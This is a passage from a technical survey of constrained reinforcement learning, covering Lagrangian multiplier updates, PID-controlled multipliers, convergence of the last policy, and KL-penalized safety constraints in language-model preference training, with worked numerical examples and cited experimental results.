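These examples are relevant to a wider dispute over Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári considers the hypothesis too limiting for problems with constraints. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified the exact conditions under which it holds and showed that constrained goals can break two of them. One is independence, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed equally with a third. Suppose one option earns 1 but breaks the limit, and another earns 0.5 within it, so the designer prefers the second. If each is mixed equally with a very safe option that earns nothing, both mixtures can fall within the limit, and the designer then prefers the first because it earns 0.5 rather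 than 0.25. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that outside trivial cases, no reward based only on the current state and action ranks all policies as a constrained goal does. They add that some reward of this kind can still make any one chosen policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state and doesn't randomize. Whether rewards can express constrained goals therefore depends largely on what it means to express a goal. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat rewards as a notation whose meaning lies in the preferences they represent. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, agree that no fixed reward captures constrained goals, but show that ordinary reinforcement learning can still pursue them if a second player keeps changing the reward.

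### How a KL penalty breaks the tie

Preference training of language models usually includes a KL penalty, which removes the ties. The penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it is not a fixed reward for each response, and there need not be a best policy that never randomizes.

For a given prompt x, the objective at price λ is

Σ_y π(y|x) · (r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

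where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the divergence of the policy from the starting model. To find the maximum, define a new distribution:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) / Z_λ(x).

Here Z_λ(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r − λc = β log(π_λ/π_ref) + β log Z_λ.

Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z_λ(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

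The first term does not depend on the policy. The divergence in the second is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. So π_λ is the only best policy at price λ. If some policy stays strictly within the limit, the duality gap is zero and the constrained optimum is among the maximizers at λ*. Since there is only one maximizer, the right price does determine the right distribution.

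The two-state example shows the effect. Suppose the starting policy moves half of the time when it is on the left, and β is 0.1. The best policy at price λ moves with probability σ((1 − λ)/0.1), where σ is the same function as in the reward model. This probability is 0.5 at a price of 1 and 0.12 at a price of 1.2. It is 0.25, the value that meets the floor, at a price of about 1.11.

A weak penalty gives less protection. With β at 0.01, raising the price from 0.98 to 1.02 cuts the probability of moving from 0.88 to 0.12. The best policy is still unique at every price, but a small error in the price again produces a large error in behavior. The penalty also changes the problem, because π* is now the policy with the best reward after subtracting the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Under the formula, a high enough reward can still offset any finite cost.

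With the formula, developers can look for the price before they train anything. Averaged over prompts, the dual function is

D(λ) = β · E[log Z_λ(x)] + λd,

and Z_λ(x) is itself an average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the starting model's responses. They can therefore sample responses from the starting model, score them and search for the price that minimizes D. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this to split the work into two stages, first finding the price and then training the model once at that price. The paper also contains a proof that near the best price D curves upward like a bowl, which helps a search to settle there.

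Latham and Moharrami (2026) derive the same formula in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. They note that the resulting policy meets its requirement only on average over a fixed distribution of prompts. Computing the formula exactly can be practical if the model chooses from a short list of candidate answers, but they call exact computation a substantial assumption for unrestricted text.

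### What a limited network loses

The formula describes a distribution over all possible responses, and a language model can only approximate it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, measure the approximation error with a number ν, which is like the ε of Paternain and colleagues but also covers errors in the divergence from the starting model. As in the earlier theorem, the error in the best bound is at most proportional to ν. But the reward and safety of the trained policy may be off by an amount proportional to √ν, which is much larger when ν is small, so making the approximation a hundred times better improves this guarantee only tenfold.

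By the derivation above, if a policy's objective falls short of the maximum by δ, its average divergence from π_λ is δ/β. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, its response probabilities can then differ from those of π_λ by as much as √(2δ/β) in total. The objective is nearly flat around its peak, so a policy can score almost as well as π_λ and still behave noticeably differently. A smaller β flattens the peak and weakens the guarantee.

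The best price for the network can also differ from the best price for unrestricted distributions. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training a 7-billion-parameter model to be more helpful while requiring its average safety score to exceed the starting model's by at least a set amount, which they varied between 3 and 9 points. Setting the requirement relative to the starting model avoids a problem that Latham and Moharrami point out. Preference data determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so an absolute threshold is meaningless until someone chooses a zero point.

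The one-shot method computed its price from the formula and kept it fixed during training. It tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones. Zhang and colleagues' method started from the same price but adjusted it between rounds of training, using the safety scores of 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. With the same number of passes through the training data, it came closer to the targets across the whole range and gave more helpful answers at a given level of safety. Training and evaluation used the same reward and cost models, so these results show how closely each method hit the measured target, which may differ from how safe people would judge the answers to be.

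## How the multiplier is learned and why costs overshoot

Lagrangian methods start with a guess at the multiplier, usually close to zero, and correct it while the policy trains. The policy therefore breaks the limit until the multiplier has risen far enough. The rule that updates the multiplier largely determines how long this takes and, if a robot is learning in the real world, how much damage the violations cause.

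### The training loop

The most common version is PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of experience. It typically gives no further credit once an action has become 20 percent more or less likely than it was under the policy that collected the batch. With a multiplier, as Stooke and colleagues set it out, the loop runs as follows:

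1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Average the total costs of the episodes to estimate J_C.
3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is the multiplier's learning rate.
4. Change the policy's weights to raise (J_R − λJ_C)/(1 + λ).
5. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

Step 3 moves the price λ toward the lowest point of the dual function D. If the limit is 25, the average cost is 45 and η is 0.035, the price rises by 0.7. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the price from going negative, which would reward causing harm.

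For step 4, the algorithm estimates how much more reward and cost followed each recorded action than the policy usually gets from the same state. Earlier methods trained one network to predict the combined score r − λc, but its predictions go out of date whenever λ changes. Stooke and colleagues therefore train one network to predict reward and another to predict cost, then combine the two using the current λ.

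Dividing by 1 + λ gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ). When λ is 1 they count equally, and when λ is 9 cost has 90 percent of the weight. The division doesn't change which policy is best for a given λ, but it keeps a high λ from producing huge changes to the policy's parameters, which can destabilize learning. It also means the policy learns very little about reward while λ is high.

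### Why convergence proofs keep the multiplier slow

Step 3 follows the slope of D only if the measured cost comes from the policy that is best at the current price. Step 4 improves the policy only a little, so the measured cost partly reflects earlier, usually lower, prices. If λ changes slowly enough, the policy can get close to the best one for each price before the price changes again, and the measured cost then moves λ in the right direction.

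According to Spoor and colleagues, Vivek Borkar's 2005 convergence proof requires the policy and its value estimates to change on a faster timescale than the multiplier. Stooke and colleagues note the drawback that training may produce many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) reverse the order in their proof in *CSPO*. They cap the multiplier, keep its step size constant and let the policy take very small steps. The number of steps grows as 1/ε⁶, where ε is the error they accept, so ten times the accuracy takes a million times as many steps. The result is also weaker, because the policy that training reaches may be far from the best one, even though it meets the limit to within ε and small changes to its weights no longer help.

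### Violation sets the price

The example of the robot choosing its speed shows how the update finds a price. The robot's limit is 3 and its correct price is 4. Suppose the price starts at 0, η is 0.5, and the robot immediately picks the best speed for each price.

| Round | Price | Speed | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.125 | 1.125 |
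| 4 | 2.31 | 3.84 | 0.84 |

Each excess is three quarters of the one before, so their infinite sum is 2/(1 − 0.75) = 8. Multiplying this sum by the learning rate gives the correct price, 0.5 × 8 = 4.

This is true of any run, because each update adds η times the current excess to the price. After K rounds, as long as the update has never had to clip the price at zero,

λ_K = λ_0 + η · (sum of all excesses),

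and therefore

total net violation = (λ_K − λ_0)/η.

If clipping occurs, it leaves the price higher than the sum alone would, so the total net violation is less than this formula gives. The formula holds for any network, task or policy algorithm. If the correct price is above the starting price, the policy has to break the limit by a fixed total amount before the multiplier can reach the correct price. Better policy optimization can change how that total is spread over the rounds, but not its size.

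With a learning rate of 0.035, raising the multiplier by 1 takes about 29 units of summed excess. Spoor and colleagues collect 20 episodes per round, so in a navigation task this is roughly 570 extra steps in hazards, which are harmless in simulation but could destroy a real robot.

The equation applies to the measured costs and to plain steps of size η. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, lists the multiplier's optimizer as a setting, and an optimizer that rescales each step breaks the exact equality. Rounds below the limit also cancel rounds above it in the total, so a run that swings widely can do far more harm than its net violation suggests.

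The total also depends on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but the correct price becomes ten times as high. At the same learning rate, the robot must accumulate ten times as much violation to reach that price. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that a price of 1 always gives the two equal influence. They tested the correction on the goal-seeking robot with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. The three runs were nearly identical with the correction but developed very differently without it.

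### Starting higher or moving faster

According to the equation, raising either λ_0 or η reduces the violation. If the speed robot starts at a price of 2, its total excess falls from 8 to 4. If it starts at 6, it never breaks the limit, but it drives at a speed of 2 in the first round and earns 16 instead of 21. By the time the price settles, it has given up about 18 points of reward.

A designer who doesn't know the correct multiplier can't tell whether a starting value is too high or too low. OmniSafe warns that a high starting multiplier or learning rate may lead to low reward, while low values may lead to violations. Belouadah and colleagues saw both problems when they varied the starting multiplier of PPO-Lagrangian. High values often produced overly cautious policies, and low ones could produce long violations or swings in cost.

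A price that is too high can also take longer to correct than one that is too low. When costs can't be negative, the policy can undershoot the limit d by at most d, so the price falls by at most ηd per round. The price can rise by much more than that, because an episode may cost many times the limit. An excessive starting price can therefore take especially long to correct when the limit is tight. At a learning rate of 0.035, the price can fall by up to 0.875 per round with a limit of 25, but only by 0.035 with a limit of 1.

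A higher rate helps the speed robot up to a point. With η = 2, the price jumps from 0 to 4 after one round, and the total excess is only 2. With η = 3, it jumps to 6, falls to 3, rises to 4.5 and gradually settles. With η = 4, it alternates between 0 and 8 forever, while the speed alternates between 5 and 1. The average speed is 3, although the robot never drives at 3.

Real cost estimates are also noisy, and the update multiplies the noise by η along with the signal. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) note in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that λ moves in the wrong direction if the true cost is just below the limit and the estimate is just above it. Reward estimates don't need to be as accurate, since they can still guide the policy as long as they rank the actions correctly.

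### How lag causes oscillation

So far the robot has adjusted to each new price at once. A neural network takes only a few gradient steps per round, so its behavior lags behind the price. Suppose the robot changes its speed each round by only a tenth of the slope 10 − 2v − λ, again starting at a speed of 5 and a price of 0, with η = 0.5.

After five rounds the price has passed its correct value of 4, but the robot is still driving at a speed of almost 4. That is over the limit of 3, so the price keeps rising. It peaks at about 5.4 after ten rounds, just as the speed drops below the limit. The price is now far too high, so the robot slows to about 2.6 before speeding up again. By the time it first meets the limit, it has accumulated an excess of 10.8, compared with 8 for the robot that adjusts at once. It later offsets the difference by driving below the limit, which reduces its reward.

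Physicists would recognize this motion as that of a weight on a spring. Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, made the comparison in 1987 while studying neural networks that had to satisfy constraints. They combined the equations for the network and the multiplier into a single equation for a mass with friction. If α is the policy's step size and the steps are small, the robot's version is

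v″ + 2αv′ + αη(v − 3) = 0,

where v′ is the rate at which the speed changes from round to round and v″ is the rate at which v′ changes. The last term pulls the speed toward the limit like a spring, and the middle one slows it like friction. Working through the equation, we find that the speed swings around the limit whenever η is greater than α. This is the requirement for a slow multiplier again, in a form that can be checked by hand.

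Platt and Barr found that strengthening the constraint first produces damped swings, then makes them faster and delays convergence. The damping comes from the curvature of the objective, which is the 2 in the equation above. A linear objective has no curvature, so when they applied their basic method to one, recovering a message from a noisy signal, it oscillated without settling, much as Samuelson's linear example had. They stopped the oscillation by adding a penalty on the square of the violation. The penalty supplies the missing damping, and it doesn't move the solution because it is zero where the constraint holds. Penalty strengths from 0.02 to 2.0 worked.

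A CMDP is also linear when written in terms of occupation measures. The network's weights add curvature, but that curvature may not be large enough, or have the right sign, to damp the swings.

The multiplier update is what engineers call an integral controller, as Stooke and colleagues recognized. Such a controller sets its output according to the sum of all past errors. If someone turns up a heater's knob a little every minute that the room is too cold, the knob will be at its highest setting yet when the room reaches the right temperature, and the room must overheat before anyone turns the knob down. The multiplier behaves the same way. In one of their runs, the cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

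### PID multipliers

Industrial controllers usually add two more terms to the integral. The proportional term responds to the current error and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. Together they make a PID controller. Stooke and colleagues introduced this kind of controller for learned multipliers in 2020. With Δ for the current excess J_C − d, their rule first updates the running sum

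I ← max(0, I + Δ)

and then sets the price to

λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_C − previous J_C)).

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are called gains. When K_P and K_D are zero, the rule is the ordinary update with learning rate K_I. The derivative term responds only to increases in cost, so it can raise the multiplier before the cost reaches the limit without impeding decreases in cost.

The proportional term alone can't keep the speed robot within its limit. If the price were simply 2(v − 3), the robot would settle at a speed of 4 and a price of 2, permanently over the limit, because this price is positive only while there is an excess. The integral term accumulates past excesses, so it can keep the price positive after they have gone.

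With both terms, at K_I = 0.5 and K_P = 2, the sluggish robot's price is 5 in the first round and drifts down to 4. The excess runs 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on, as it did for the robot that adjusted at once, and the speed never drops below the limit. The total excess is still 8, because the proportional term ends at zero and the integral term alone has to produce the price of 4. PID control therefore removes the swings, but the net violation needed to reach the price stays the same unless K_I rises.

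Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym with robots ranging from a simple one with two motors to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. To compare runs, they added up how far the cost exceeded the limit in each training round. They counted rounds below the limit as zero, which keeps them from cancelling out violations in other rounds.

In their experiments, the ordinary update produced overshoot or slow oscillation in most environments. Raising the learning rate on a Doggo task made the swings smaller and shorter until they disappeared. The spring model alone would not predict this, since a faster rate makes the speed robot's undershoot deeper. The swings probably shrank because Doggo's costs climb as it learns to move, and a fast multiplier can stop the climb early.

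The faster rate also reduced the final return. On another Doggo task, Stooke and colleagues compared K_I = 0.1 with K_I = 0.001. At 0.1, the price jumped between its extremes from one round to the next. While the price was high, the reward had almost no weight in the update, so the robot spent many rounds learning only to avoid cost. With a K_I of 0.001 and a proportional term, the price stayed fairly steady and the robot learned about reward in every round. On all four tasks they examined closely, adding the proportional term reduced the summed violation for values of K_I below 0.1. Above that, the integral term dominated. On the second Doggo task, a derivative term also removed the remaining overshoot and slowed the cost's rise toward the limit.

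Several later methods achieve a similar effect in other ways. According to *SPPID* (2026), PID control of multipliers corresponds to a family of gradient methods for the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the squared violation to the ordinary Lagrangian, as Platt and Barr's remedy does. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every state its own multiplier and strengthens the penalty when violations persist. The violation after each of its updates equals the change in the multiplier divided by the penalty strength, which is the equation for total violation applied to a single step.

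### How the updates compare in practice

Spoor and colleagues tested multiplier updates on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in a study they revised in March 2026. They trained at 25 fixed multiplier values per task to trace the frontier between return and cost. They then compared the ordinary gradient update, a PID update and a fixed multiplier chosen from that frontier, at two cost limits per task. They repeated each configuration ten times, for a total of 2,480 training runs of 35 million steps each.

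On PointCircle1 the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above, while on PointButton1 its slope hardly changes. On the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot has to respect a speed limit, the curve is steep below 25, flatter up to about 300 and then steep again. The true frontier is concave and can't steepen after flattening, so training on Hopper achieved less than was possible.

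No update was best throughout, as a selection of the results shows:

| Task and limit | Gradient: return | Gradient: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, 10 | 6.62 | 9.06 | 22.34 | 27.47 |
| PointCircle1, 25 | 41.80 | 19.94 | 46.10 | 23.37 |
| PointButton1, 25 | 5.59 | 26.73 | 5.41 | 24.85 |
| Hopper, 25 | 1,683 | 24.54 | 1,444 | 26.56 |
| Ant, 25 | 3,387 | 27.75 | 3,332 | 18.60 |

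Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost at the end of training was within the limit 12 times with the gradient update and 9 times each with PID and the fixed price. Some of the misses were tiny, such as 25.35 against a limit of 25. But on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the PID robot got its high return by running up a cost nearly three times the limit.

That result reflects the choice of gains more than PID control itself. Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, which they describe as the most common in practice. Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparisons, at least 2,500 times as large, so the later test included almost no proportional control. The integral gain was also much smaller than the gradient update's learning rate of 0.035. For the integral term to raise the price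 by 1, the excesses have to add up to 10,000. Over the 1,750 rounds of a run, the robot would have to exceed the limit by an average of almost 6.

The PID price on PointGoal1 may therefore still have been rising when training stopped. This would also fit the better result on PointCircle1, where lightly penalized policies have costs above 150, so their excesses add up to 10,000 within about a hundred rounds.

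Belouadah and colleagues ran PID control on the same PointGoal1 task with a limit of 25 and had the opposite problem. Their robot nearly met the limit, with a cost of 25.1, but its return was only 6.36, while Spoor and colleagues' robot had a cost of 30.84 and a return of 24.73. The two groups used the same software library, but their networks, training lengths and controller settings differed. A designer therefore can't predict much from knowing only that a robot was trained with PID control.

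Belouadah and colleagues also measured how long policies took to return below the limit after breaking it. PID control recovered faster than the ordinary update on seven of nine tasks but produced more violations on seven of the nine. These findings are compatible because a controller that holds the cost close to the limit will cross it often and return quickly, whereas a slower one will cross it less often but stay above it longer.

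Their method, CSPO, temporarily raises the multiplier whenever the policy breaks the limit. They divide the increase by the square of the cost gradient's length, so the correction is smaller where a small change in the weights has a large effect on cost. CSPO recovered faster than the ordinary update on all nine tasks. On PointGoal1 it needed about 3 rounds, compared with 7, and ended with a return of 23.8 and a cost of 23.7. The increase disappears once the policy meets the limit, so it doesn't change the solution. But the method needs accurate estimates of the cost gradient, which are hard to get when costs are rare or change abruptly.

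Tuning is harder with several limits because every multiplier acts on the same policy. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, with several constraints, PID multipliers held costs fairly steady near their limits only in a narrow range of gains, such as K_I = 0.001. The robustness that Stooke and colleagues reported for a single cost may not extend to several.

Another approach is to change the target. An untrained policy's cost may be far above the limit d, and trying to close the gap at once drives the price too high. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, start with a target equal to the current cost and lower it smoothly to d. They also estimate how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the price and correct for that drift. They report up to 74 percent fewer violations and up to 89 percent smaller ones. The designer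 must accept some violation early on, because the temporary target is looser than the real limit.

### Restricting each update

Other methods try to keep every new policy within the limit instead of waiting for a price to take effect. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, solves a small constrained problem at each update. It uses gradients to predict how a change in the weights would affect reward and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one. If there is no such change, it takes a step that only reduces cost. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, start from a policy that meets the limit and use it to derive a condition on expected future cost in every state. Any policy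 that satisfies all these conditions also meets the overall limit, so they adjust either the weights or the individual actions until the conditions hold. In theory, every policy produced during training is then safe to use, which they note Lagrangian training does not guarantee. In practice, both methods rely on approximations, and CPO also needs computationally intensive matrix calculations and a search for a safe step length. In Belouadah and colleagues' comparison with a limit of 25, CPO's final cost was 19.6 on the Ant task, but 26.9 on PointGoal1 and 33.3 on a task in which a car-like robot has to press buttons.

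## Which policy the convergence guarantees cover

Many convergence proofs for primal-dual training apply to the average over all the policies a run produces, but people use the last one. When the constrained quantity oscillates around its limit during training, the average can meet the limit even though the last policy violates it.

### What the standard bound permits

The usual bound follows from the link between the price and the total net violation. If λ starts at 0, that total is at most λ_K/η after K rounds, so

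average violation ≤ λ_K/(ηK).

If the price stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks toward zero as training continues. For example, with a learning rate of 0.035 and a price of 1 after 1,750 rounds, the average cost exceeds its limit by at most 0.016.

If the cost alternates between 0 and 50 under a limit of 25, the average violation is zero, so the bound holds. But half of the policies exceed the limit by 25, and training may well stop on one of them.

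The guarantee applies to a mixture, in which the developer stores every policy and draws one at random for each episode. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that this takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn may break the limit badly. Practitioners therefore deploy the last policy and give up the guarantee. Averaging the networks' weights cannot replace the mixture, because the resulting network does not behave like the average of the originals. Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) tried this in *ReLOAD* on a problem with only two states, and the averaged network failed to converge.

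They also trained a simulated walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. Within a single run, the walker switched between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which met the limit but left the task undone. Learning still looked stable when they averaged the curves of several runs, so averaging over runs can hide these swings just as averaging over training time can.

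### Counting only the violations

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, call this effect cancellation of errors. Their stricter measure gives no credit for policies below the limit:

Σ_k max(0, J_C(π_k) − d).

In the alternating example, this total grows by 12.5 per policy on average, while the signed total keeps returning to zero. Later papers call the first total strong regret and the second weak regret. A claim of "zero constraint violation" may refer to either. For instance, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (Aggarwal, Mondal and Bai, 2024) adds up the costs of a whole run before setting negative values to zero, so steps under the limit still cancel steps over it.

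Efroni and colleagues studied agents that learn an unknown environment in the tabular setting, where states and actions are few enough for the algorithm to store a separate entry for each combination. Two of their four methods plan each episode by solving a linear program based on the observations so far, and the strict total for these methods grows no faster than about √K over K episodes. The other two are Lagrangian methods, which take less computation, but Efroni and colleagues could bound only their signed total. They left open whether Lagrangian methods could do better.

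Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proved a √K bound on the strict total for a Lagrangian method. The method needs a policy already known to stay strictly within the limits, which the agent runs at first, until it has learned enough about the environment to explore. Every episode with a violation of at least ε adds at least ε to the total, so the bound allows at most about √K/ε such episodes. If training lasts a hundred times as long, their guaranteed maximum share of all episodes falls to a tenth of what it was.

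That method solves a demanding optimization problem in every episode. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) kept the updates of ordinary primal-dual training, which take little compute, and still proved that the strict total grows more slowly than K. Their bound of K^0.93 is weak, since halving the guaranteed average violation would take about 20,000 times as many episodes. Their method did better than this in simulation.

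The simulation used a random environment with five states, five actions and five steps per episode. The researchers set reward and safety against each other, because otherwise a policy can easily satisfy both and no swings occur. The ordinary method kept violating the constraint throughout the run. A higher learning rate made its swings faster but not smaller. The ordinary method looked better than the new one when judged by the signed total.

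Even a strong regret bound allows some violations, because an agent with no prior information about its environment can only learn which actions are unsafe by trying them.

### Optimistic updates

We can see why the last policy keeps circling by reducing the problem to two numbers. Let x be the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit and y the amount by which the price exceeds its correct value. Suppose each round lowers x by ηy and raises y by ηx, with no damping. Then x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² per round, so the pair spirals outward. With η = 0.5, a pair that starts at x = 1 and y = 0 is 9.3 away from the solution after 20 rounds.

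Optimistic methods replace the current gradient g_k with

2g_k − g_{k−1}.

This predicts the next gradient by assuming it will change by as much as it just did. The correction bends the path inward. With the same starting point and step size, the distance after 20 rounds is about 0.015.

ReLOAD applies the optimistic correction to both the policy and the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that on some problems, training never settles if only one of the two is corrected this way. Correcting both is less convenient than correcting only the multiplier, as PID control does, because it requires changing the policy's training algorithm.

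The proof that the last policy converges represents the policy by its occupancy measure and assumes exact gradients. It also covers the case where several policies score equally well at the best price. Training still ends at one that solves the constrained problem, because the policy and price converge together to a point where changing either one alone would not improve its objective.

With neural networks, the two gradients in the correction have to come from the same experience, or their difference mostly reflects the change of data. ReLOAD therefore keeps a copy of the previous value network and evaluates both networks on the current batch. No proof covers this version. Moskovitz and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, using tasks and limits that made ordinary methods oscillate. On every task, it finished with a higher average score than methods using PID-controlled or fixed multipliers.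 The score was the reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit, so a high score does not show that a robot stayed within the limit. The walker did stay under its height limit, by learning to move forward on its knees.

The researchers had to look for such tasks because an existing benchmark used limits too extreme to cause oscillation. When a limit is close to the highest or lowest achievable cost, either the reward or the cost dominates, and the solution is nearly the best policy for that one score. In Szepesvári's two-state example, if the second score must average at least 0.2, the agent is never allowed to move, and any price above 1 keeps it still. If the floor is −0.6, the agent is always allowed to move, and any price below 1 makes it do so. The price has to be exactly right only for floors in between. A method that looks stable on a benchmark with extreme limits may therefore oscillate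 at moderate limits.

### Regularization

Another way to stop the circling is to add curvature. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, add two small terms to the Lagrangian. One is a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The other is τλ²/2. The entropy bonus works like the KL penalty in preference training and leaves only one solution, so ties disappear. The term in λ changes the multiplier update to

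λ ← max(0, (1 − ητ)λ + η(J_C − d)).

The price now loses a small fraction of its value every round, which damps the oscillation. In the two-number example, if we also multiply both x and y by 1 − ητ each round, the spiral turns inward as long as η is less than about 2τ.

This stability makes the solution less accurate. A positive price λ stops changing only when the cost exceeds the limit by τλ, so the regularized solution violates the limit slightly. A smaller τ reduces this violation but also requires smaller steps. To bring both the violation and the loss of reward below ε, Ding and colleagues make τ proportional to ε² and η proportional to ε⁴. The number of rounds then grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so ten times the accuracy takes about a million times as many rounds. For problems with several constraints, the 2024 analysis by Müller and colleagues gives 1/ε¹⁰.

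Ding and colleagues also analyzed an optimistic method, whose error shrinks by a constant factor in every round. For this they assume that an episode may start in any state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often. The factor depends on the problem and can be very close to 1.

They compared both methods with ordinary primal-dual training and PID control in a simulation, using a step size of 0.1 for all four. The ordinary method oscillated, and its final policy violated the constraint. PID control hardly oscillated but ended far from the optimum. The optimistic method reached the highest reward, and the regularized one, with τ at 0.08, ended slightly below it. Both met the constraint at the end. By the formula above, the regularized method could meet it exactly only if its price had fallen to zero, so any remaining excess must have been small.

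These results assume exact gradients and a separate set of action probabilities for every state. Ding and colleagues extended the regularized method to log-linear policies, which compute action probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features. In this setting, errors in estimating action values affect the final policy, and a smaller τ amplifies them. To reach a final error of ε, these errors must shrink in proportion to ε⁸. The extension does not cover neural networks, because they learn their own features.

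### Augmented Lagrangians

The augmented Lagrangian adds curvature only to the charge for cost. In the version with a limit on cost, the policy maximizes

J_R − (μ/2) · max(0, J_C − d + λ/μ)²,

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. The robot with three gears and an average limit of 3 shows how this removes a tie. At the correct price of 5, every mixture of driving fast and stopping scored the same.

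A mixture with an average cost of C earns 5C. Setting the slope of the new objective to zero gives

C = 3 + (5 − λ)/μ.

At a price of 5, the robot's best average cost is 3, which is the limit. At a wrong price, the cost misses the limit slightly instead of jumping to 0 or 5. With μ = 10 and a starting price of 0, the cost is 3.5. Lu and colleagues' update then raises the price by μ/2 times the excess, to 2.5, which lowers the cost to 3.25. In the next round, the price rises to 3.75 and the cost falls to 3.125. The cost keeps approaching the limit without dropping below it.

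The drawback is that the penalty depends on the square of an expected cost, so each step's cost is in effect charged at a price of λ + μ(J_C − d), which changes as the policy improves, much as it does under the proportional term of a PID controller. Lu and colleagues therefore run policy optimization on this moving objective until it is nearly solved, and only then update λ. For tabular and log-linear policies, they prove that the last policy comes within ε of both the optimum and the limit after about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. They have no such proof for neural networks. On simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium, their method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, despite its stronger theory.

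### Training against a tighter limit

These guarantees still allow the last policy to exceed its limit d by some ε. A designer can remove the excess by training against a tighter limit, d − κ, with a margin κ of at least ε.

*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) uses such a margin to get zero violation and a reward within ε of the best. Its method needs about 1/ε² samples, compared with 1/ε⁵ for the best earlier result. The method applies to tabular problems and needs a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action it queries. It returns the average of the occupancy measures from all rounds, so the zero-violation guarantee covers the averaged policy. Ding and colleagues show that a suitable margin gives the same result for the last policy of their methods, once training has run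 long enough.

We already know that tightening a limit by κ reduces the reward by at least λ*κ. The loss also has an upper bound. Suppose some safe policy has a cost of d − ξ. If the agent follows it in a share κ/ξ of episodes and the best policy in the rest, the average cost is at most d − κ. The loss is therefore at most κ/ξ times the difference in reward between the two policies. For the robot that chooses its speed, with a limit of 3 and a margin of 0.1, these bounds are 0.4 and 0.7, and the actual loss is 0.41. If even the safest policy only just meets the limit, ξ is small and a small margin may lose much of the reward.

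For large networks, no theorem gives a value for ε, so designers have to choose the margin from measurements. Spoor and colleagues' goal-seeking robot overshot by enough that it would need a margin of several units, which could sharply reduce its return, as a tighter limit did. A margin also helps little when costs swing widely. If they alternate between 25 above the target and 25 below it, the designer would have to set the target at zero to keep every policy within a limit of 25.

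### A guarantee for language models

With the KL penalty used in preference training, each price has a single best distribution over responses, but training can still fail to converge. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows this with one prompt and two possible responses. The first response earns a reward of 1 and the second earns 0, but the safety constraint allows the first at most 30 percent of the time. The starting model already gives the first response exactly 30 percent of the time, so it is the best policy. With a weak KL penalty of 0.05 and large steps, ordinary primal-dual training kept oscillating around this solution, while an optimistic version converged to it.

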